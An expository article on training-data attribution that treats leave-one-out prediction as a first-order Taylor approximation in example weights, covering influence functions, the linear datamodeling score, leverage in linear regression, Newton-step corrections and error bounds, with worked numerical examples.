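# Leave-one-out prediction as a first-order Taylor approximation in training-data attribution

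## Predicting a retrained model from the weights on its training examples

Training-data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. Researchers use it to find mislabelled or poisoned examples and to put a value on data. The basic question is how the model would behave if it had been trained without example i.

The effect of removing a training example can be measured exactly by deleting it, retraining from scratch, and comparing the two models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, rejected this method as prohibitively slow. One of their test cases, a logistic regression on handwritten digits, had 55,000 training images, so measuring every image's effect would take 55,000 retraining runs. Covering every group of examples would take far more, because n examples have 2ⁿ subsets.

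Most attribution methods train the model once and estimate how its output would change if it were retrained without a given example. They give each training example a weight, take the derivative of the output with respect to that weight, and extrapolate linearly to a weight of zero. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. How closely it matches the retrained model's output depends on the model, the example, and how accurately the derivative was estimated.

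### Data weights and the model output function

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set the problem up in a form that covers linear regression and large neural networks alike. Give example i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 keeps the example, 0 removes it, and 0.5 leaves it in at half strength. The vector w of all n weights then describes a dataset. A learning algorithm A turns w into trained parameters, and everything else about training (architecture, optimiser, learning rate) belongs to A. Finally a measurement φ reads one number off the trained model, such as its loss on one test example. Chaining the two gives the model output function:

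f(w) = φ(A(w))

In linear regression, A(w) is the θ that minimises the sum of wᵢ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and φ might be the squared error on a test point. In this case f has a closed form, but for most models it doesn't, so evaluating f at each new w requires a training run.

Write **1** for the vector of all ones, which is ordinary training on all the data (the full-data point), and eᵢ for the vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. The leave-one-out (LOO) effect of example i is

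f(**1** − eᵢ) − f(**1**)

that is, the measurement without the example minus the measurement with it. If the measurement is test loss, a positive LOO effect means that the example was helping.

Papers differ in how they scale the training loss and in the sign they give an effect. Here, the training loss is the weighted sum over examples, and an effect is always the value after removal minus the value before. Koh and Liang average the loss instead, so in their notation removal changes an example's weight by −1/n, and their influence is n times the derivative with respect to wᵢ. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes its influence-function score as the effect of giving an example more weight, but its printed formula has the sign of removal.

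This approach assumes that the loss is a sum with one term per example. Deng, Tang and Ma (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, point out that ranking losses, contrastive losses and the Cox regression loss used in survival analysis do not split this way, because one term can involve many examples. An example is then either present or absent, and a weight in between has no obvious meaning, so there is no derivative to take with respect to that weight. They use a finite difference instead.

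### One gradient for every removal

Let gᵢ be the derivative of f with respect to wᵢ at the full-data point. The vector g of these derivatives is the influence function, and the first-order Taylor expansion of f around **1** is

f(w) ≈ f(**1**) + Σᵢ gᵢ(wᵢ − 1)

Setting wᵢ to zero and leaving the other weights at one gives a predicted LOO effect of −gᵢ. Setting the weights of a whole set S to zero gives a predicted effect of minus the sum of gᵢ over the members of S. The gradient does not depend on S, so one gradient yields predictions for all subsets at once, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. For twenty training examples, the gradient has twenty entries, which are enough to compute a prediction for each of more than a million possible removals.

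The first-order approximation requires assuming additivity, meaning that the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of the predicted effects of removing each member. Park and colleagues observe that a first-order Taylor expansion in the loss weights is equivalent to this assumption. Influence functions introduce it through the expansion, while Shapley values (a game-theoretic scheme for dividing credit) and datamodels (regressions fitted to the outputs of many retrained models) adopt it explicitly as an axiom.

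*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy case in which adding up leave-one-out effects gives the wrong prediction. The model is trained on four groups of data and succeeds only if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. If any single group is removed from the full set, the model still succeeds, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. The sum of these effects is also zero, which implies that removing groups 1 and 2 together would change nothing, but the model fails without them.

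The same drop in accuracy occurs with real retraining. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers on subsets of eight data groups and fitted a kernel regression, which can represent joint effects, to some of the outcomes. On held-out subsets, the regression's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retrained results. When they instead summed one score per group, computed from the same regression, the correlation fell to 0.386.

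### Removal is a full step

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0. This step has length one regardless of the dataset's size.

The line is often accurate all the same, and the simplest possible model shows why. Let the "model" be the average x̄ of n numbers, which is the θ that minimises the sum of wᵢ(θ − xᵢ)², and let the measurement be that average itself. Differentiating gives gᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/n. So

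- the linear prediction for removing xᵢ is −(xᵢ − x̄)/n;
- the true change is −(xᵢ − x̄)/(n − 1).

The prediction falls short of the true change by a fraction 1/n, which is 10% with ten numbers and about 0.002% with 55,000. The weight changes by the same amount in both cases, but with more numbers it controls a smaller share of the total loss, so the curvature is smaller. The second derivative with respect to wᵢ is −2(xᵢ − x̄)/n², which is smaller than the first by a factor of about n. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) builds its theory on the tendency of a fitted optimum to depend less on any fixed set of points as the data grow.

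This is only a tendency, because an example that is the only one of its kind can determine much of the fit however large n is. The prediction also becomes less accurate when many examples are removed at once. If k numbers are removed from the average, the true change divides by n − k but the linear prediction still divides by n, so after removing half the data the predicted change is half the true one. One can keep more terms of the Taylor series, as *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) does, but then a single list of per-example scores is no longer enough.

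### Why a prediction and a retrained model can disagree

In the example of the average, the derivative is exact and the prediction is for the same retraining that one would carry out. The whole gap between the predicted and true change is therefore linearisation error, the part of the true change that a straight line misses because f curves. In deep networks, f can curve sharply. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not smooth in the data weights, so a slightly larger change in a weight can change the output by a very different amount.

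The derivative may also be wrong. For a large network g has no simple closed form, and most methods substitute an approximation that they can afford. A bad estimate of g spoils the prediction even where f is perfectly straight. (Differentiating through every step of the training run gives g exactly, at a much higher price.)

Finally, the calculation and the retraining may concern different counterfactuals. Training is random, so two runs on identical data give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish what a newly trained model would do on average from what this particular run would have produced on other data with the same initialisation and data order. A prediction can be right about one of these and wrong about the other. "Retraining" can also mean continuing to train an existing model. When Koh and Liang checked their predictions on a convolutional network, they removed each example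 and trained the finished network for another 30,000 steps rather than starting over.

Partially removing an example, by retraining with wᵢ = 1 − ε for smaller and smaller ε, can help show whether the prediction error comes from an inaccurate derivative or from curvature. If g is exact and f is smooth, the error shrinks like ε² and the effect like ε, so the error becomes a smaller fraction of the effect. If g is inaccurate, that fraction approaches a nonzero constant. The test only works cleanly when the randomness of training is held fixed, because otherwise the noise between runs hides a small effect.

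### The linear datamodeling score

Checking leave-one-out predictions one at a time requires retraining the model for each example, which the method was meant to avoid. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests predictions on random subsets of the training data and takes less computation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes LDS as the standard metric in the field.

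1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, a fixed fraction of n.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the measurement for one test example. To dampen the randomness of training, repeat with several random seeds and average; five is a common choice.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains. This sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by recorded output, and take the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's rank correlation).
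5. Do the same for other test examples, reusing the retrained models, and average the correlations.

With gᵢ as each example's score, the sum over the retained examples differs from the Taylor prediction only by a constant, so both give the same ranking. An evaluation score of 1 means the predicted ordering is perfect, and 0 means it has no relation to the actual ordering. Park and colleagues report that the evaluation requires 100 to 500 trained models.

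The score uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. Heidari and colleagues point out that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged. For example, if we predict how an average of n numbers changes when we remove random halves of the data, the linear prediction is half the true change for every subset, yet the ordering is perfect and the LDS is exactly 1. This also matters in practice. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two competing methods to match the spread of the true losses before plotting the two against each other.

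A shift common to all subsets disappears in the same way. Every retrained model has lost the same amount of data. Suppose this raises the test loss by 0.3 for all of them. A method that predicts no average change doesn't score any lower for missing the increase, although someone about to delete half a dataset would probably want to know about it. A good LDS on large random subsets also doesn't establish that the individual leave-one-out effects are right, since those subsets are far from the full-data point.

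Noise from random seeds can also lower the score. Vary and colleagues show that the leftover noise multiplies the correlation by 1/√(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of seeds per subset and λ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves much the same.) For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, they estimate a median λ of 3.43, so with five seeds even a perfect predictor would score only about three quarters. For the language model BERT on a question-answering task, λ is 0.19, and a perfect predictor would score close to 1. An LDS of 0.5 therefore means different things on the two tasks, unless one corrects for the noise as Vary and colleagues do.

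### From the jackknife to machine learning

Statisticians left out one observation at a time long before the method was used to explain neural networks. Maurice Quenouille introduced the procedure in 1949, and John Tukey named it the jackknife in 1958. It recomputes an estimate n times, leaving out a different observation each time, and uses the results to assess the estimate's bias and variance.

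Jaeckel (1972) took the step to derivatives in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum from June 1972. Jaeckel noted that omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the difference goes to zero. This amounts to the Taylor expansion around the full-data point, written in different notation.

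Frank Hampel had developed much the same idea for a different purpose, in work going back to 1968. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative to find out which estimators a few bad observations could upset. Breheny shows in his lecture notes on nonparametric statistics that the ordinary jackknife replaces Hampel's derivative with a finite difference, using a step of −1/(n − 1). Gottlieb (2003), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of the Jackknife and Infinitesimal Jackknife Variance Estimators*, proved that for certain smooth statistics the ordinary and infinitesimal jackknives give the same variance in the limit of large samples. This result is not enough for attribution, which needs the effect of each observation to be right, because the variance pools all n effects.

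Koh and Liang brought the technique to modern machine learning in 2017, using a formula they credited to Cook and Weisberg's work in the early 1980s. The formula computes the derivative from the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex. Neural networks violate that assumption, but Koh and Liang reported that the formula still gave useful information when applied to them.

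## Exact algebra: the derivative at a minimum, checked on linear regression

When training finds the unique minimum of a smooth loss, the derivative gᵢ has an exact formula. The initialisation, learning rate and data order don't matter, because every run that converges ends at the same parameters. In linear regression, the leave-one-out effect also has a closed form, so we can compare the first-order prediction with the exact effect using only algebra.

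### Differentiating a minimum

Write ℓⱼ(θ) for the loss on example j, and θ(w) for the parameters that minimise the weighted sum Σⱼ wⱼℓⱼ(θ). The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so

Σⱼ wⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ(w)) = 0

This is the stationarity condition, and it holds at every w. A small change in wᵢ has two effects on the left-hand side. It changes how much ∇ℓᵢ counts, and it moves θ, which changes every gradient in the sum. The sum stays at zero, so the two effects cancel. Differentiating with respect to wᵢ gives

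∇ℓᵢ(θ(w)) + [Σⱼ wⱼ∇²ℓⱼ(θ(w))] dθ/dwᵢ = 0

At the full-data point the matrix in brackets is H, the Hessian of the summed training loss. With θ̂ for the parameters that ordinary training produces, the solution is

dθ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

This calculation assumes that θ(w) is differentiable. If the gradients are continuously differentiable and H is invertible, the implicit function theorem implies that, for all weights close to **1**, the stationarity condition has exactly one solution near θ̂, and that this solution is a differentiable function of w.

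The theorem tracks only one stationary point as the weights change. Strict convexity rules out any others, so a retrained model must end up at that same point. Without strict convexity, the formula can give the correct derivative for one minimum while a new training run converges to another.

Removing example i lowers its weight by one, so the predicted change in the parameters is +H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂). Averaging the loss instead of summing it gives the same prediction, because the factors of n cancel.

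A regularisation penalty belongs to no training example, so it should keep its full strength when an example is removed. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) ensures this with a weighted objective that divides the data loss by n even when some weights are zero and leaves the penalty unchanged. Retraining with standard software may instead average the loss over the n − 1 remaining examples and keep the same penalty coefficient, which makes the penalty slightly weaker relative to the summed data loss. This shifts the parameters by an amount of order 1/n, which is also the typical order of a leave-one-out effect, so the prediction and the retrained model would disagree even if the derivative were exact and f were linear.

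### From the parameters to the measurement

The measurement φ depends on the weights only through θ, so the chain rule gives

gᵢ = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

and the predicted LOO effect is −gᵢ. If φ is the loss on a test example, the prediction compares two gradients, one from the test example and one from the training example, after H⁻¹ has rescaled them. When they point in similar directions the predicted effect is positive, so the training example counts as helpful.

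Koh and Liang examined what each factor contributes, using a logistic regression that classifies handwritten 1s and 7s. In that model the training gradient is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so badly fitted examples get more influence. When they dropped this factor, they overestimated the influence of many images that the model already classified confidently. The inverse Hessian is large in directions where the training images hardly vary, because moving the parameters in those directions barely raises the loss on the rest of the data. When they dropped the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label came out as helpful and every other image as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the inner product of two images can't be negative. When they included it, many images with the same label as the test image came out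 as harmful.

The vector H⁻¹∇φ(θ̂) is the same for every training example, so one can compute it with one linear solve and then take its dot product with each training gradient to get the predictions for all n examples. According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting H directly takes about np² + p³ operations for p parameters, which is feasible for a small regression but not for a network with millions of parameters.

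Some published influence scores don't estimate the LOO effect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) derives the formula from leave-one-out retraining in the same way, but then drops the constant 1/n and rescales the gradients to unit length so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate. Scores like these can still rank the training examples for a given query, but they no longer estimate how far the measurement would move if an example were removed.

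### Two straight lines instead of one

The formula for gᵢ approximates the parameters as a linear function of the data weights and the measurement as a linear function of the parameters. Either approximation can fail while the other holds.

One can approximate the change in parameters linearly without also linearising the measurement φ. Lev and Wilson describe a *plug-in* estimator, which computes the predicted parameters θ̂ + H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) and evaluates φ on them exactly. The alternative, which they call the linearised influence approximation, replaces φ with its first-order expansion around θ̂. The two agree whenever φ is linear in θ, for example when it is the output of a linear model on a test input. They differ most when φ is a test loss near its minimum. If the model fits the test example perfectly, ∇φ is zero, so the linearised estimate is zero for every removal, even though any change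 in the test prediction would raise the loss.

The plug-in estimator needs a separate evaluation of the measurement for each removal, and its predictions for groups are no longer sums of per-example scores. Most attribution methods therefore linearise both steps.

If the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and the model is their mean, the model's value is 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The change predicted by the linear approximation is −(10 − 4)/5 = −1.2, which would give a mean of 2.8.

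Now let the measurement be the squared error of the mean against a test value of 3. The squared error is 1 with all five numbers and 0.25 without the 10, a true change of −0.75. The derivative of the squared error at a mean of 4 is 2, so the linear prediction is 2 × (−1.2) = −2.4. This is more than three times the true change, and it implies a squared error of −1.4, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. The plug-in estimator computes the squared error at 2.8, which is 0.04, so it predicts a change of −0.96.

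| New mean used | Squared error extended as a line | Squared error evaluated exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction, 2.8 | −2.4 | −0.96 |
| True value, 2.5 | −3.0 | −0.75 |

Most of the error here comes from the measurement. As the table shows, correcting the predicted mean but keeping the linear approximation to the squared error makes the prediction worse, changing it from −2.4 to −3.0. This happens because the predicted mean moves too little and the linearised loss falls too fast, so the two errors partly cancel when neither is corrected.

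Partial removal confirms that the derivative itself is exact. Reducing the 10's weight by a tenth changes the squared error by about −0.230, while the linear prediction is −0.240, an error of about 4%. Reducing the weight by a hundredth gives an error of about 0.4%.

### Removing one example from a linear regression

In linear regression the loss on example i is (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)². Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs xᵢ, and let rᵢ = yᵢ − θ̂·xᵢ be the residual. Then ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = −2xᵢrᵢ and H = 2XᵀX. The twos cancel, and the predicted parameter change for full removal is −(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ.

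For the exact answer, lower the weight of example i from 1 to 1 − t, which removes a share t of it. The new parameters θ satisfy

(XᵀX − t xᵢxᵢᵀ)θ = Xᵀy − t xᵢyᵢ

The old parameters satisfy XᵀXθ̂ = Xᵀy. Subtracting (XᵀX − t xᵢxᵢᵀ)θ̂ from both sides leaves

(XᵀX − t xᵢxᵢᵀ)(θ − θ̂) = −t xᵢrᵢ

Suppose that the change θ − θ̂ is some multiple c of the vector (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. The left-hand side is then c(1 − t hᵢ)xᵢ, where hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ is a single number. Both sides are now multiples of xᵢ, and matching them gives c = −t rᵢ/(1 − t hᵢ). So

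θ − θ̂ = −t(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ / (1 − t hᵢ)

For t = 1 this is a classical result, which the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves using the Sherman–Morrison formula for inverting a slightly altered matrix. The derivative with respect to t at t = 0 is −(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ, which matches what the implicit function theorem gives.

The true change and the linear prediction point in the same direction and differ only in length. For full removal, the linear prediction is 1 − hᵢ times the true parameter change. The same factor applies to the change in any measurement that is linear in the parameters. The mean is the special case where every input is 1, so hᵢ = 1/n. With five numbers, the factor is 0.8, which matches the 1.2 out of 1.5 found above.

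The linear prediction underestimates the parameter change because it uses rᵢ, the residual on example i from a model already fitted to that example. A model fitted without example i has a residual of rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) on it, which is larger in magnitude. Substituting this leave-one-out residual for rᵢ in the linear formula gives the true parameter change.

An L2 penalty on the parameters doesn't disturb the algebra. Adding λ‖θ‖² to the summed loss turns XᵀX into XᵀX + λI wherever it appears as a matrix to be inverted, and everything else goes through. This makes every hᵢ smaller, so the linear prediction captures a larger fraction of the change. (Damping adds the same kind of term to the Hessian but leaves the training objective alone, so it has no such guarantee.)

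### Leverage

Statisticians call hᵢ the leverage of example i. It depends only on the inputs, and *Linear Model and Extensions* lists its relevant properties. Leverage lies between 0 and 1. If the label yᵢ rises by one unit and the model is refitted, the fitted value for example i rises by hᵢ. In a model with an intercept, leverage equals 1/n plus a term that grows with the squared distance of xᵢ from the centre of the data (measured relative to how much the inputs spread in each direction). An example with unusual inputs has few neighbours to constrain the fit, so its own label largely determines the prediction there.

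The leverages also add up to the number of parameters p, so their average over the n examples is p/n. This ratio is a quick check on when to trust the linear prediction. A regression with 10 parameters and 1,000 examples has an average leverage of 0.01, and the prediction for a typical example is about 1% too small. With 500 parameters, the average is 0.5, and the prediction for an example with average leverage is half the size it should be.

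The prediction fails completely when an example's leverage is exactly 1. The model then passes through the example whatever its label, so the residual and the predicted change are both zero. Without the example, the regression has no unique solution.

### A line with one distant point

A straight line fitted to five points shows how bad this can get. The inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the labels are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0. The first four points lie exactly on a line of slope 1, but the fifth is far to the right and far below that line, which lowers the slope of the fit to −0.083.

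| x | y | Leverage | Residual | Predicted change in slope | True change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.363 | −1.465 | −0.075 | −0.117 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.277 | −0.382 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.223 | 0.701 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.201 | 1.783 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.936 | −0.637 | 0.069 | 1.083 |

The point at x = 10 has a leverage of about 0.94, so the linear prediction is only about 6% of the true change. Removing that point raises the slope to 1, but the predicted slope is −0.014, which is still downward.

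The derivative is exact here as well, and all the error comes from curvature that the tangent at full weight doesn't capture. Removing half the last point's weight moves the fitted slope only from −0.083 to −0.018. With a tenth of the weight left, the slope is 0.31. It rises the rest of the way to 1, nearly two thirds of the whole change, as the last tenth of the weight is removed.

Adding terms to the Taylor series improves the approximation very slowly. The exact formula for full removal contains 1/(1 − hᵢ) = 1 + hᵢ + hᵢ² + …, and *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) proves that a Taylor approximation of order k keeps exactly the first k terms of this series. It therefore misses a fraction hᵢᵏ of the change. For the point at x = 10, the second-order approximation captures 12% of the change, and capturing 90% takes 35 terms.

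The predictions also rank the points incorrectly. Removing x = 0 is predicted to change the slope the most, by −0.075, but removing x = 10 actually changes it about nine times as much as removing x = 0. Each prediction equals the actual change multiplied by 1 − hᵢ, so examples with high leverage rank too low, and these are often the ones that someone looking for influential data most wants to find.

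Hu and colleagues prove that influence functions can rank the wrong example first in a family of linear regression problems where only two examples carry noise, as long as those two have different leverages. They use this result to argue against the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models. The common view is right when there are many examples, few parameters and no outliers, because all leverages are then small. Hu and colleagues also note that predictions can correlate highly with true effects overall and still mislead about the extreme examples.

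### The Newton correction

In linear regression, dividing the prediction by 1 − hᵢ corrects it. For other models, a single step of Newton's method makes the same correction. A Newton step fits a quadratic to a loss, using the gradient and Hessian at the current parameters, and moves to the minimum of that quadratic.

Apply this to the training loss without example i, starting from θ̂. The gradient of the full loss at θ̂ is zero, so the gradient of the reduced loss is −∇ℓᵢ(θ̂). Its Hessian is H − ∇²ℓᵢ(θ̂). The predicted change in the parameters is then

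(H − ∇²ℓᵢ(θ̂))⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

compared with H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) for the linear prediction. The only difference is that the Newton step subtracts the removed example's own curvature from the Hessian.

Newton's method approximates the loss with a quadratic, so when the loss is itself quadratic, one step gives exactly the retrained parameters. In linear regression, subtracting the left-out point's Hessian from the full Hessian produces the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) that the first-order approximation lacks. For the point at x = 10, this gives the correct slope of 1.

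The terminology is a little confusing because Koh and Liang also describe the ordinary influence function as a single Newton step, but their step uses the Hessian of all the data. The corrected Hessian appears partway through their derivation, where the matrix to be inverted includes the reweighted example's second derivatives. They then keep only first-order terms in the weight change, which removes the correction. This is valid for an infinitesimal change, but for full removal it omits the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ).

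Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace the Newton version to Pregibon (1981) and explain that people rarely use it at scale because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each removal, while the linear prediction uses one for all removals. Single-example removals have a shortcut when the loss depends on θ only through the product θ·xᵢ, as in logistic regression. The example's own curvature is then aᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ for some number aᵢ, and the Newton step equals the linear prediction divided by 1 − aᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ, which has the same form as one minus the leverage. *Newfluence* (2025) uses a matrix identity of this sort, the Woodbury formula, to avoid inverting a separate Hessian for every example. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds up such single-example steps to predict the effect of removing a group.

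The Newton step is no longer exact when the loss isn't quadratic. For example, a logistic regression with only an intercept, fitted to ten coin flips with two heads, has one parameter, the log-odds of heads, which equals ln(2/8). Removing one of the heads changes it to ln(1/8), a true change of −0.693. The linear prediction is −0.5, and the Newton step gives −0.556. The Newton step subtracts the removed flip's curvature, but it still uses the curvature of the other nine flips at θ̂, which changes as the parameter moves. Further Newton steps would close the gap, but taking them amounts to retraining the model.

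A related formula for models of this type evaluates the Hessian at the *leave-one-out* parameters instead. According to *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026), the formula's error shrinks like 1/n up to logarithmic factors. It is more useful for analysis than for prediction because it requires the parameters being predicted.

The Newton step also does nothing about the line through the measurement. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026) work through a case of this in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*. They study attacks that try to tell whether a given record was in the training set, and the relevant measurement is the loss on the removed example itself. In linear regression that loss is rᵢ² with the example in the training set and rᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)² without it. The increase has three estimates:

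- the linear prediction is 2rᵢ²hᵢ;
- the Newton step, with the loss still extended as a line, gives 2rᵢ²hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ);
- the exact increase is the Newton estimate plus rᵢ²hᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)².

The distant point at x = 10 lies close to the fitted line, with a squared error of 0.41. Refitting without the point raises this error to 100, an increase of 99.6. The linear prediction of the increase is 0.76. The Newton step gives the exact refitted parameters, but extending the squared error as a line to those parameters predicts an increase of only 11.9. The fitted value at x = 10 moves by 9.4 units, and the line misses the upward curvature of the squared error over that distance. Evaluating the squared error directly at the Newton parameters gives the full increase of 99.6.

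## Proofs: how large the error of the linear prediction can be

In linear regression, leverage gives the exact error of the linear prediction. Other models have no such formula, but researchers have bounded the error under assumptions about the loss, the data and the number of parameters. The tightest bounds are for convex models with few parameters, and most of the bounds do not apply to deep networks.

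### A fixed number of parameters

Suppose the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive level in every direction. Because the loss is summed over n examples, this minimum curvature grows in proportion to n, and we write it as μn. Let G be the length of the removed example's gradient.

Let θ₋ᵢ be the parameters after retraining without example i. The gradient of the reduced loss is zero at θ₋ᵢ, and at the old parameters θ̂ it is −∇ℓᵢ(θ̂). The difference between these two gradients equals the displacement multiplied by H̄, the average Hessian of the reduced loss along the straight path from θ̂ to θ₋ᵢ. So

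θ₋ᵢ − θ̂ = H̄⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

This is exact. The linear prediction is the same expression with H in place of H̄. Both matrices have curvature of at least about μn, so the true and predicted changes are both at most about G/(μn). Their difference is

H̄⁻¹(H − H̄)H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

The matrix H − H̄ stays bounded as n grows. It contains the Hessian of the removed example and the change in the other n − 1 Hessians along the path. Each of these Hessians changes in proportion to the length of the path, which is of order 1/n, so their total change stays bounded. The two inverses contribute a factor of 1/n each, so the error is of order 1/n². With ten times as much data, the effect of removing an example is about ten times smaller and the error is about a hundred times smaller.

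Lev and Wilson collect bounds of this order for cross-validation, machine unlearning and data attribution. Approximating the measurement linearly adds an error proportional to the square of the parameter change, which is again of order 1/n². However, if the measurement's gradient is zero at θ̂, as for a perfectly fitted test example, the effect of removing a training example is itself only of order 1/n², so the relative error doesn't shrink with more data.

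These rates hold for the exact Hessian. Many methods substitute the Fisher information matrix, which takes less computation because it needs only first derivatives of the model's outputs. Lev and Wilson prove that the error bound then gains a term proportional to the model's errors on its training data. The term is zero if the model fits every example perfectly. Otherwise it shrinks no faster than 1/n, which is the order of the effect being predicted. The substitution can therefore leave a relative error that persists as the dataset grows, whereas the relative error from curvature disappears.

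### A bound for one particular dataset

An asymptotic rate gives no guarantee for the dataset at hand. Giordano and colleagues prove one for the first-order infinitesimal jackknife, with constants that one can in principle calculate from the data. They assume that

- the average Hessian has a bounded inverse everywhere in the allowed region of parameters, not just at θ̂;
- each example's gradient is continuously differentiable, and near θ̂ the Hessians change at a limited rate;
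- the gradients and Hessians have bounded mean squares over the dataset.

The error bound depends on how much the reweighting changes the gradient and Hessian of the average loss. For a new weight vector w, the gradient changes by the average of (wⱼ − 1)∇ℓⱼ(θ) over the examples, and the Hessian changes by the same average with Hessians in place of gradients. If both changes have size at most δ at every θ in the region, and δ is below a threshold set by the other constants, then the parameter error is at most a constant times δ². When k of the n examples are removed, δ is at most k/n times the size of the largest individual gradient or Hessian. If those sizes stay bounded, the error is at most of order k²/n².

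Older theory required a uniform bound on the individual gradients, which fails even for the average of normally distributed numbers, because the largest number keeps growing with the sample size. The theorem of Giordano and colleagues requires only that the gradients' mean square stay bounded. Under this weaker condition, the largest gradient can grow like √n, and the error bound for the worst removal weakens to order 1/n, which is as large as a typical leave-one-out effect. But the theorem also applies to one removal at a time, so the error bound is still of order 1/n² for an example whose own gradient and Hessian are bounded.

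Deep networks don't satisfy these assumptions. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, so there are many equivalent minima, and the Hessian can't be positive definite throughout a region that contains them. Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum. For non-convex models, Lev and Wilson instead use a result that links Fisher-based influence to the proximal Bregman response function, which describes adjusting the trained network rather than retraining it from scratch.

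### Parameters that grow with the data

The constants in these bounds can depend strongly on p. *Rescaled Influence Functions* works out the bound of Giordano and colleagues for least squares with p independent, normally distributed inputs. For a single removal, the bound on the error grows like p⁴/n², ignoring logarithms, while the effect of the removal is of order 1/n. The bound is therefore informative only when n is well above p⁴, which is 100 million for a model with 100 parameters. The actual relative error is much smaller, about p/n, which is 1% for the same model with 10,000 examples.

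However, the linear prediction fails when p grows in proportion to n, because the average leverage, p/n, then stays constant. If p/n is 0.5 and all leverages are equal, the prediction is half the true parameter change, whether there are a hundred examples or a million.

For instance, suppose the data come in pairs and the model estimates a separate average for each pair. With 50 pairs, there are 100 examples and 50 parameters. If one pair is 2 and 6, its average is 4. Removing the 2 raises the average to 6, a change of 2, but the linear prediction is 1. Collecting more pairs increases n but adds no information about this average, so the prediction never improves.

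The 1/n² proof fails because it treats the size of the removed example's Hessian as a constant. In least squares that Hessian is proportional to xᵢxᵢᵀ, and for inputs with p coordinates of similar size, its size grows in proportion to p. Removing one example then takes away a fraction p/n of the curvature in the direction of its input, and the linear prediction does not account for this loss.

Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, study this regime for regularised models whose loss depends on the parameters only through θ·xᵢ. Their aim is leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each retrained model on the example it didn't see and averages the results. They replace each retraining with one Newton step on the reduced loss. Let ℓ̇ᵢ and ℓ̈ᵢ be the first and second derivatives of the loss on example i with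 respect to θ·xᵢ, and let hᵢ be the leverage, now computed with the curvature of the loss and the penalty included. The approximate leave-one-out (ALO) value of θ·xᵢ is

θ̂·xᵢ + (ℓ̇ᵢ/ℓ̈ᵢ) · hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

Without the Newton correction, the last factor would be just hᵢ.

Rahnama Rad and Maleki prove that, under what they call minor assumptions about how the data are generated, the difference between the approximate and exact cross-validation estimates goes to zero with overwhelming probability as n and p grow together. The result holds even if p exceeds n and doesn't require most of the true coefficients to be zero. They also extend the formula to penalties with a kink, such as the lasso. Their method needs one fit, one matrix inversion and two matrix multiplications instead of n fits.

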